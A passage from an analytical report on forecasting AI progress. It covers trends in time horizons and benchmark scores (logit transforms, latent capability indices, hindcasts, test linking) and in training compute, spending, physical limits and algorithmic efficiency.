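METR's series is barely above the threshold of 0.19. Time horizons grew by about 1.6 doublings a year from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4, and by about 2.4 a year from there to Opus 4.5. The midpoints of those two periods are 3.4 years apart, so k is about 0.23, though this estimate is noisy. Extending this acceleration would add about 7 doublings to a five-year forecast, but a single speed-up in 2024 explains the evidence at least as well.

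Curvature is easier to justify when the forecaster has information about it from outside the series, because the data then don't have to determine the bend by themselves. For example, a logistic curve for a single benchmark has a known ceiling of 100%. A forecaster may also have evidence that limits on spending or chip supply will slow growth by a certain date.

For time horizons, it is better to use an exponential for the central forecast and the other shapes to widen the error band. The forecaster can give each shape a probability and read the median and the band from the combined distribution. Averaging the curves on the log scale doesn't work, because one infinite forecast makes the average infinite. Suppose the curves in the first table are given probabilities of 60% for the exponential, 20% for the logistic, and 10% each for the quadratic and the hyperbola. The median for five years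 ahead is then the exponential's 4,096 hours, and an 80% band runs from 16 hours to about 93,000, before allowing for error in the curves themselves.

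## Forecasting benchmark scores

Time horizons have no known upper limit, but a benchmark score can't pass 100%, and a straight-line trend eventually will. In July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set of these problems (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). A line through these two scores rises by 6.6 percentage points a month. It would pass 100% within two weeks of the second score and reach 177% by September 2027.

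### Log-odds

The usual remedy is the logit transform, which replaces a score p, written as a fraction, with the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

| Score | Odds of a right answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

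Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a forecaster can extend a straight line through them and convert the result back into a percentage. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 20% last year to 50% today. The odds quadrupled, and a straight line in log-odds assumes that they will quadruple every year:

| Method | Last year | Today | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
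| Line through the scores | 20% | 50% | 80% | 110% | 140% |
| Line through the log-odds | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98.5% |

The two methods agree for the first year because the logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle. Mid-range scores therefore give little evidence about which method is right.

### Trouble near the floor and the ceiling

The transform magnifies noise at both ends of the scale. If a model answers n independent questions, the standard error of its log-odds is roughly

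1 / √(n · p · (1 − p))

With 50 questions, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.28 at a score of 50% and 0.65 at a score of 5%. At 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite. The corrected Tier 4 set has 43 problems, so a model that misses two has log-odds of 3.0 and a model that misses one has 3.7. A single problem can therefore move the end of the trend line a long way.

Forecasters can avoid the infinite log-odds of scores of 0% or 100% by fitting the curve to the counts of right and wrong answers, as logistic regression does. They can also fit an S-shaped curve directly to the percentages by least squares, but this gives scores near 0% little influence. A rise from 1% to 5% may reflect a year of progress and is 1.7 units of log-odds, but it is only four percentage points.

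The real limits of a benchmark may also differ from 0% and 100%. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25%. Errors in the answer key can hold even a perfect model below 100%. If the forecaster knows the floor and the ceiling, the fix is to rescale the score before taking log-odds:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Rescaling for a floor of 25% turns a score of 40% into 20% and lowers its log-odds from −0.41 to −1.39. Rescaling for a ceiling of 90% turns a score of 85% into 94% and raises its log-odds from 1.7 to 2.8. The floor is easy to work out, but the ceiling usually isn't, because people find many of a benchmark's errors only when strong models disagree with the answer key. Epoch AI's June 2026 update of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

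Even with the right limits, Tier 4 provides very little data for forecasting. From July 2025 to September 2026, the best log-odds rose by about 6.6 units, if the original and corrected sets are comparable. At a steady pace, the score would have risen from 10% to 90% in about nine months. The best earlier models solved too few problems to locate the curve, and Epoch AI has since declared the tier saturated. A five-year forecast from this series would cover a period more than six times as long as the useful data.

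### Building an index from many benchmarks

A latent index gets around the ceiling by treating each score as evidence about an underlying capability that has no upper limit. The model behind the ECI gives every AI model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function. The log-odds of the score are therefore α_b · (C_m − D_b), and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

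The index can compare models that have no useful benchmark in common. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 1. On the old one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the new one, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, which puts C two units above B. C is then four units above A, although A would score about 2% on the new benchmark and C about 98% on the old one.

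Ho and colleagues drop models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the links between benchmarks depend on models scored on several of them. They then estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, with a mild penalty on large values. They fix the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate from 1,324 scores.

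The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it does not assume that capability grows linearly over time. Among models that set a record when released, capability grew by an estimated 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's growth is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis on random subsets of the benchmarks, the median was 0.54, so the result does not depend on any single benchmark.

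The growth rate also helps to explain why some benchmarks have such short lives. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units of log-odds, and a benchmark's log-odds rise by 0.55 · α a year:

| Slope α | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years |
| 2 | 4 years |
| 4 | 2 years |
| 10 | 10 months |

A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty has a low slope, so it stays useful for longer, but each new model raises the score by less. Tier 4's nine months would imply a slope of about 10, or somewhat less if capability has recently grown faster than 0.55 units a year.

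### How far to extend the index

Ho and colleagues extended the trend by three years, to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They call this forecast naive because it doesn't model what drives progress. They mention that growth in compute could slow, and that the forecast would be too low if AI systems sped up AI research.

The growth rate also depends on where the data start. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. Including the sparse earlier data lowers the estimate to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the main analysis's interval. In the September 2024 hindcast, the longer series also underestimated the following year by more than the main analysis did. However, a hindcast that starts just before a speed-up favours recent data.

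Converting the index into time horizons makes these differences easier to judge. The fitted conversion is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

so 0.55 units a year means a doubling about every four months. Over five years, the growth rates of 0.55 and 0.42 differ by 0.65 units, which is a factor of 11 in the time horizon. The two ends of the main confidence interval differ by a factor of 58.

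The conversion becomes unreliable at long lead times. At a capability of 4.4 units, the formula gives a time horizon of about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Ho and colleagues report 17 weeks, which matches their formula only if a week is counted as 168 hours and the capability is about 4.5. More importantly, they fitted the formula to models with time horizons of a few hours at most, so their data don't show whether it holds for tasks that take months.

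A single capability number hides specialisation. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests working out where a photo was taken. If developers shift their effort towards skills that many benchmarks measure, the index can rise faster than capability in general. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks whose results developers publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of growth, and the difference was not statistically significant.

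### Using only record-setters

The estimate of 0.55 units a year, like most trend lines for time horizons, uses only record-setting models. These are the right group for forecasting what the best AI can do. A line through all models would measure something different, and its slope would fall if developers released more small, cheap models.

Models set records partly through lucky measurements. Suppose several equally capable models share the frontier, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest measured value is on average 0.28 doublings too high with two such models and 0.77 with ten. If the number of models at the frontier stays the same, this bias raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. If the number grows from two to ten over three years, the bias adds about 0.16 doublings a year to the slope. A five-year forecast from the latest record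 is then about 1.6 doublings too high, half from the starting level and half from the slope.

Selection can also flatten the trend. The first model in a series counts as a record whatever its score. If that score is too high by luck, no later model enters the series until one beats it. Refitting the line to the average score of the best three models at each date can help check for both effects. A large change in slope would suggest that single lucky or unlucky results influence the trend.

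A smaller bias comes from the gaps between records. A trend line fitted to record-setting models estimates how good a new record would be on a given date, but on most dates the best model is weeks or months old. If records come every three months and the trend is two doublings a year, the best available model is on average a quarter of a doubling below the line.

### Hindcasts of benchmark scores

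*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) tested forecasts based on training compute. For models with ten times as much compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the aggregate score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks in the wider BIG-Bench collection. Aggregate scores are easier to forecast because sudden jumps and stalls on single tasks partly cancel. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so these results cover fairly short lead times. They also assume that the forecaster knows how much compute future models will use.

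*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts based on compute with those based on release date. Its one-step methods use an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score directly from the date or the logarithm of compute. Its two-step methods first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then use an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score.

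One way to forecast a benchmark score is to project a general measure of capability, then estimate the score from it. Researchers have tried two such measures. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The other is the first principal component of many benchmark scores, the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. A practical advantage of this two-step approach is that data from all models can help to estimate how capability translates into scores, even though only frontier models can be used to estimate how fast the frontier moves.

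Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. These are the typical errors for frontier models across six benchmarks, in percentage points (root mean squared error):

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
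| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The intermediate measure improved forecasts that started from the release date. But using the Elo rating made forecasts that started from compute much worse, so adding a step doesn't reliably reduce error. Each test group contains only a few frontier models, and differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

To forecast future scores, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" (February 2025) predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. It does not start from compute because developers no longer publish that figure for most frontier models. The paper gives two forecasts for January 2026. The low one assumes a simple set-up with a few standard tools, and the high one assumes the best publicly known software around the model.

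| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | None |

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, one of the highest scores at the time. This score is between the two forecasts and closer to the high one, which was 6 points (0.46 in log-odds) above it. That error is small for a forecast made 11 months ahead, but the two forecasts were so far apart that most plausible outcomes would have fallen between them.

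The gap comes mainly from the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% in the simple set-up and 62% with the best public software, a difference of 1.2 in log-odds. The rise from 33% to the low forecast of 54% is only 0.9. A series that mixes set-ups can therefore show more than a year of apparent progress without any change in the model.

The high forecast also assumed a ceiling of 100%. OpenAI later audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no correct solution could pass those tests, the ceiling would be about 84%, below the high forecast.

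METR's results allow only a rough comparison with the RE-Bench forecast, because METR reports how often models succeed, while the forecast is an average score on a scale that goes above 1. On the four RE-Bench tasks where Opus 4.5 still failed some attempts, its average success rate was 25%, and Opus 4.6 reached 97% less than three months later. When scores change this fast, a forecast can go from looking much too high to looking much too low within a month.

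### Fixed models on newer questions

Scores can also change while the model stays the same. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran 19 open models on 12 datasets whose questions have dates, such as scientific papers, patents and news stories. They then predicted each model's accuracy on the next year's or next month's questions from its accuracy on older ones. They did the same with published results for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding new problems. These are the average absolute errors in percentage points:

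| Method | 12 datasets, next year | 12 datasets, next month | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Linear trend | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Damped Holt | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| ARIMA | 2.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Persistence | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Persistence uses the latest score as its forecast. ARIMA predicts a series from its own past values and past forecast errors, and Chronos-2 is a large model pretrained to forecast many kinds of time series. Forecasts based on recent scores were clearly more accurate than the average of all past scores, but the more complex methods were only slightly more accurate than simple ones. Smoothing beat persistence on the monthly data from the 12 datasets, probably because a single month's score is noisy.

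These results are weak evidence about long-range forecasts of AI capability. The models didn't improve during the test, so there was no growth to extrapolate, and every forecast was only one step ahead. Persistence would be a poor five-year forecast of the frontier. The results are relevant to benchmarks that keep replacing their questions, because a frontier trend on such a benchmark reflects both improvements in the models and any change in the questions' difficulty. For example, on newer material, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did better at questions about the news and worse at predicting scientific citations.

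### How time-horizon estimates shape the trend

METR's time horizons also come from a fitted curve, so errors in the fit can distort the estimated growth rate. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized β, the steepness of the success curve. The penalty made the curves too flat, which raised the 50% time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, making the growth trend look steeper.

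The correction cuts values by at most 20%, or 0.32 doublings. For a random walk with drift that runs from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, cutting the last value by that much lowers a five-year forecast by nearly half (about 0.9 doublings), because it reduces both the starting level and the drift.

Removing the penalty did not solve the whole problem, because failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on very short tasks but a model achieves only 90%, a flatter curve fits much better, and flattening it moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

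Errors in the estimated task lengths probably also make recent growth look too fast. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Many of the tasks that appear longest are therefore probably shorter than estimated, which inflates the time horizons of models that can do them. A rough correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% but hardly changed the estimates for models before Opus 4.5, though METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain.

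Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption, that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a flexible curve f that all AIs share:

log-odds of success = α_AI − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α_AI is the AI's ability and t is the human time. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The new model predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 scoring measures, and most of the gain was for AIs with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

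In a flat stretch, where difficulty rises little with task length, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the time horizon. Suppose a tenfold increase in task length normally adds one unit of difficulty but adds only 0.2 units between 3 and 30 minutes. An AI whose ability grows by one unit a year would go from 3 to 30 minutes in about ten weeks, then need a full year to reach 5 hours. A forecaster who extrapolated from those ten weeks would overestimate the later growth rate by a factor of five.

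METR's own trend avoids most of this distortion because its straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch. Its published time horizons almost exactly match Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates once these are put on the same scale (R² = 0.996), so extending METR's line is much like extending an ability index. The weak point is converting future ability into hours of work, because METR's suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours. Nobody knows whether f stays straight, flattens or steepens beyond that length, and a five-year forecast lies almost entirely in that range.

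### Linking old and new tests

When a test becomes too easy, its makers replace it, and forecasters have to connect the two sets of results. The simplest way is to shift the new results up or down until they line up with the old ones. This preserves the growth rate only if one unit of progress on the old test equals one unit on the new test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checks this by fitting

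new result = a + b · old result

to systems that took both tests. If b is 1, a shift is enough. If b differs from 1, the new test stretches or compresses the trend.

Using seven systems, Costa found a slope of 1.206 on a log scale between METR's old and new suites, so each doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. This accounts for nearly all of the change in METR's estimate of the post-2024 doubling time, which fell from 108.9 days on the old suite to 88.6 days on the new one. Dividing 108.9 by 1.206 gives about 90 days.

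At 108.9 days per doubling, five years gives 17 doublings on the old suite, which the slope converts to about 20 on the new one. The slope's 95% interval, 1.021 to 1.390, gives a range of 17 to 23. Leaving out one system at a time moves the slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system explains why it is above 1. Noise in the old time horizons tends to lower a slope of this kind, so the true slope could be higher. But the comparison covers only seven systems, and Costa calculates that it could reliably detect only a departure from 1 of at least about 25%.

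The result of such a comparison can also depend on the scale. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with more answer options. For six systems that took both, Costa found a slope of 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the percentages. The log-odds slope is close to 1, so a constant shift between the tests looks adequate on that scale. But the interval for that slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16, so growth on the two tests could still differ by about 20%.

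Forecasters can't easily check METR's trend against other sources. In Costa's audit of 62 selected AI systems, METR's newer suite supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Only seven systems had both a time horizon and a published estimate of training compute, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon. Forecasts that agree may therefore share the same measurement errors.

The links would be more reliable if more systems were scored on both tests. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 systems for METR's suites and 23 for the MMLU tests, if the noise stays the same. Fewer would be needed if the systems were chosen from across the old test's whole range, because widely spaced scores determine a slope more precisely.

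## Forecasting training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute has a longer and more consistent record than any capability measure, because capability tests stop being useful within a few years, while a FLOP is the same unit in 2026 as it was in 2012. Some forecasters extrapolate the compute trend, then estimate how much the extra compute would increase capability.

### How fast training compute has grown

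Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives growth rates for several groups of models, with data up to May 2024:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | From 2010 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable models | From February 2022 | 4.4-fold | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Ten largest to date | From 2010 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest to date | After 2018 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 |
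| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models to date | After mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The estimated growth rate of training compute for notable models has changed little as data came in, from about 4x a year in 2022 to 4.4x in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates growth of 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Over five years, the ends of that interval differ by 2.9 doublings, while the slowest and fastest of METR's three growth rates for time horizons differ by about 11.

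However, growth in training compute among the ten largest models slowed around 2018, and a curve with a break fitted better than a plain exponential in every one of Epoch AI's resamplings. One possible reason is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so developers could scale them up quickly until they needed dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, and the size of the slowdown depends on which systems are included and how the break is modelled. Including two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers the growth rate after the break from 4.2 to 3.3. Leaving them out but letting the trend jump at the break raises it to 4.8.

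The trend for language models broke for a different reason. Their training compute began far below that of the largest AI systems and caught up around 2020, when its growth slowed to the general pace. The growth rate of a group that is still catching up is a poor guide to the frontier. Extending the 9.5-fold annual rate for five years gives 77,000-fold growth, compared with about 3,100-fold at five times a year.

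Epoch AI also ran a check on past models. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of four- or fivefold a year comes within about a factor of two of its estimates for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. However, those rates come from data that include both models. A proper hindcast has to use the rates that a forecaster could have estimated in June 2020, which were 3.2 for notable models and 6.9 for the ten largest:

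| Growth rate used | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold a year | 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6.9-fold a year | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 27 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the outcome | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

After three and a half years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 15. The growth rate for the ten largest models, the natural choice for forecasting the next record, overestimates Gemini Ultra's training compute by more than a factor of five because it includes the faster growth before 2018.

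### GPT-5 and the missing data

Each main GPT model before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much compute as its predecessor. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Capability still rose by about a normal year's progress on the scale Ho and colleagues built.

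Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers trained their models. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as the post-training that follows. New post-training methods for reasoning then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could match an earlier one that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. OpenAI could not yet apply the new methods at the scale of GPT-4.5, and it was under pressure to release something soon.

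GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most models with state-of-the-art performance used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much. The largest training runs kept growing, but they often produced models that weren't the best. A forecaster who extends the trend in record compute to predict capability is therefore combining two series that track different AI models.

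Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders can't easily check. Costa found no published compute estimate for any closed 2026 model in his audit. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold each year, it would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. A forecast using Holt's method would show growth slowing because the record is flat, but it may be flat only because developers stopped publishing the figures.

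### Money, chips and power

A trend line for training compute doesn't account for what compute costs. Developers have to buy or rent compute, so its annual growth is roughly the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that spending grows 3.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar 1.49-fold, which together give 5.2-fold growth in compute. Most of that growth comes from spending, which can't keep rising at that rate for long.

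Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year, it will reach about $260 billion five years later. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates slower growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At 2.4-fold a year, the cost would reach about $40 billion, which is much easier to finance but buys less compute.

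Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which expects runs to reach nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, waiting for better chips and algorithms makes more sense than training for longer. If nothing replaced this source of growth, compute growing fivefold a year would slow to growing about threefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but this would cost more.

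A forecaster can start from these limits instead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, estimates the largest training run that each one would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest training run |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power spread over many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
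| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, which leaves a 200-fold increase, to about 6 gigawatts.

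Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached. The study assessed technical feasibility, not whether anyone will pay for such a run. A few months later, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that moving data would start to cause difficulties at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of that size, though processing more data in parallel might overcome them.

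### Trend forecasts and spending plans

Over short lead times, forecasts based on company plans and on past trends are similar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects a low double-digit figure in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. Allowing for better chips, its computing power would grow about 11-fold in two years, about half a doubling less than the 16-fold growth on the recent trend.

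The two methods' forecasts diverge later, when the leading developers can no longer raise their share of the world's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI probably used 15% to 20% of all operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

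Production could speed up, but at enormous cost. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, investment must grow 2.7-fold a year for compute to grow fourfold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual investment would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of today's world output.

The time needed to build data centres and chip factories may slow growth sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* defines lead time as the time between planning an AI model and deploying it. Renting chips takes almost no time, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year to the lead time, and investors want to see returns before they pay for the next increase.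 OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times delay it to about 2035. This estimate is rough, since the article elsewhere uses eight months instead of a year for each tenfold increase.

Spending on compute has not slowed yet. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* also places the slowdown later, forecasting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

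The table below compares forecasts for mid-2030 that start from Grok 4. The fourth row assumes that at the end of 2027 growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's current figure for growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips.

| Forecast | Largest training run in mid-2030 |
|---|---|
| Sixfold growth a year | 3.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Fivefold growth a year | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Fourfold growth a year | 5.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
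| Fivefold until the end of 2027, then 2.5-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Epoch AI's study of limits | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The central trend forecast is eight times the figure from the study of limits. It is below the top of the ranges for distributed power and for chips, so the limits don't rule it out. But they make growth below the trend much more likely than growth above it, and an error band fitted to past data would not show this asymmetry. For a five-year forecast, the fourth row is a more sensible centre than the second.

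### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ

Ho and colleagues inferred their sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from the progress that extra compute doesn't explain. If k is the gain from extra compute and Δb is the yearly progress left over, the efficiency gain is

yearly gain = exp(Δb / k)

With their averages, this is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it have large effects:

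| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues can't explain why Llama 3.1 gives such a different value, and they trust that value less than the others. Defining the frontier by the models with the best algorithms for their compute, instead of by the most capable models, raises the central estimate from 6 to 9.

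Other estimates measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper with the same first author, found a gain of about threefold a year, excluding improvements in post-training. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, estimated that the compute needed to match a capability someone has already reached falls 16- to 60-fold a year. This is called catch-up progress. It can be easier than advancing the frontier, because developers can copy known methods and train small models on the output of large ones. If so, a catch-up rate is too high for forecasting the best models.

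Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work from time horizons. They estimate that 1% more training compute raises the time horizon by γ = 0.454%, and calculate

growth of efficiency = growth of time horizon / γ − growth of training compute

with all growth rates in logarithms. The result is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval that runs from about 2 to 37. It includes post-training, but it also depends on the estimation window. With fivefold compute growth and METR's doubling times from January 2026, the same formula gives:

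| Time-horizon data | Doubling time | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.4-fold |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 14-fold |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 108-fold |

The last figure isn't a believable rate of algorithmic progress, because the formula attributes the whole speed-up to algorithms, including any benefit from letting models reason for longer before they answer. But the table shows that much of the disagreement between published estimates could arise because they cover different periods and use different measures, even if there is no dispute about algorithms.

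Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. If a new method raises the scaling exponent k by 10%, its advantage over the old method grows with compute, and the efficiency gain is 2.5 times as large for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP as for a run of 10²¹ FLOP. While compute grows fivefold a year, this one method would look like an efficiency gain of 17% every year, and that annual gain would shrink if compute growth slowed. Estimates from small models may therefore be wrong for large ones. Ho and colleagues raise the possibility that k changes but had too little data to test it.

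Over five years, a threefold yearly gain multiplies efficiency by 243, and a sixfold gain multiplies it by 7,776. A 16-fold yearly gain, the lower end of the catch-up range, multiplies it by about a million. These differences look smaller when converted into capability. The threefold and sixfold projections differ by five doublings of efficiency, which equal 2.3 doublings of the time horizon at γ = 0.454.

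The split between compute and algorithms affects a capability forecast only if one of them changes pace. Capability on Ho and colleagues' scale has grown by 0.55 units a year, while compute has grown fivefold a year. If k, the capability gained per unit of the natural log of compute, is 0.20, compute supplies 0.32 of those units and algorithms supply 0.23. If k is 0.12, compute supplies 0.19 and algorithms supply 0.36. Both values give the same forecast if these trends continue. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, capability would grow by 0.23 units a year in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

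### Time horizons when compute growth slows

Algorithms would probably not keep improving at the same rate, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues build this into a forecast of time horizons. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves according to a standard economic model of research:

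dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

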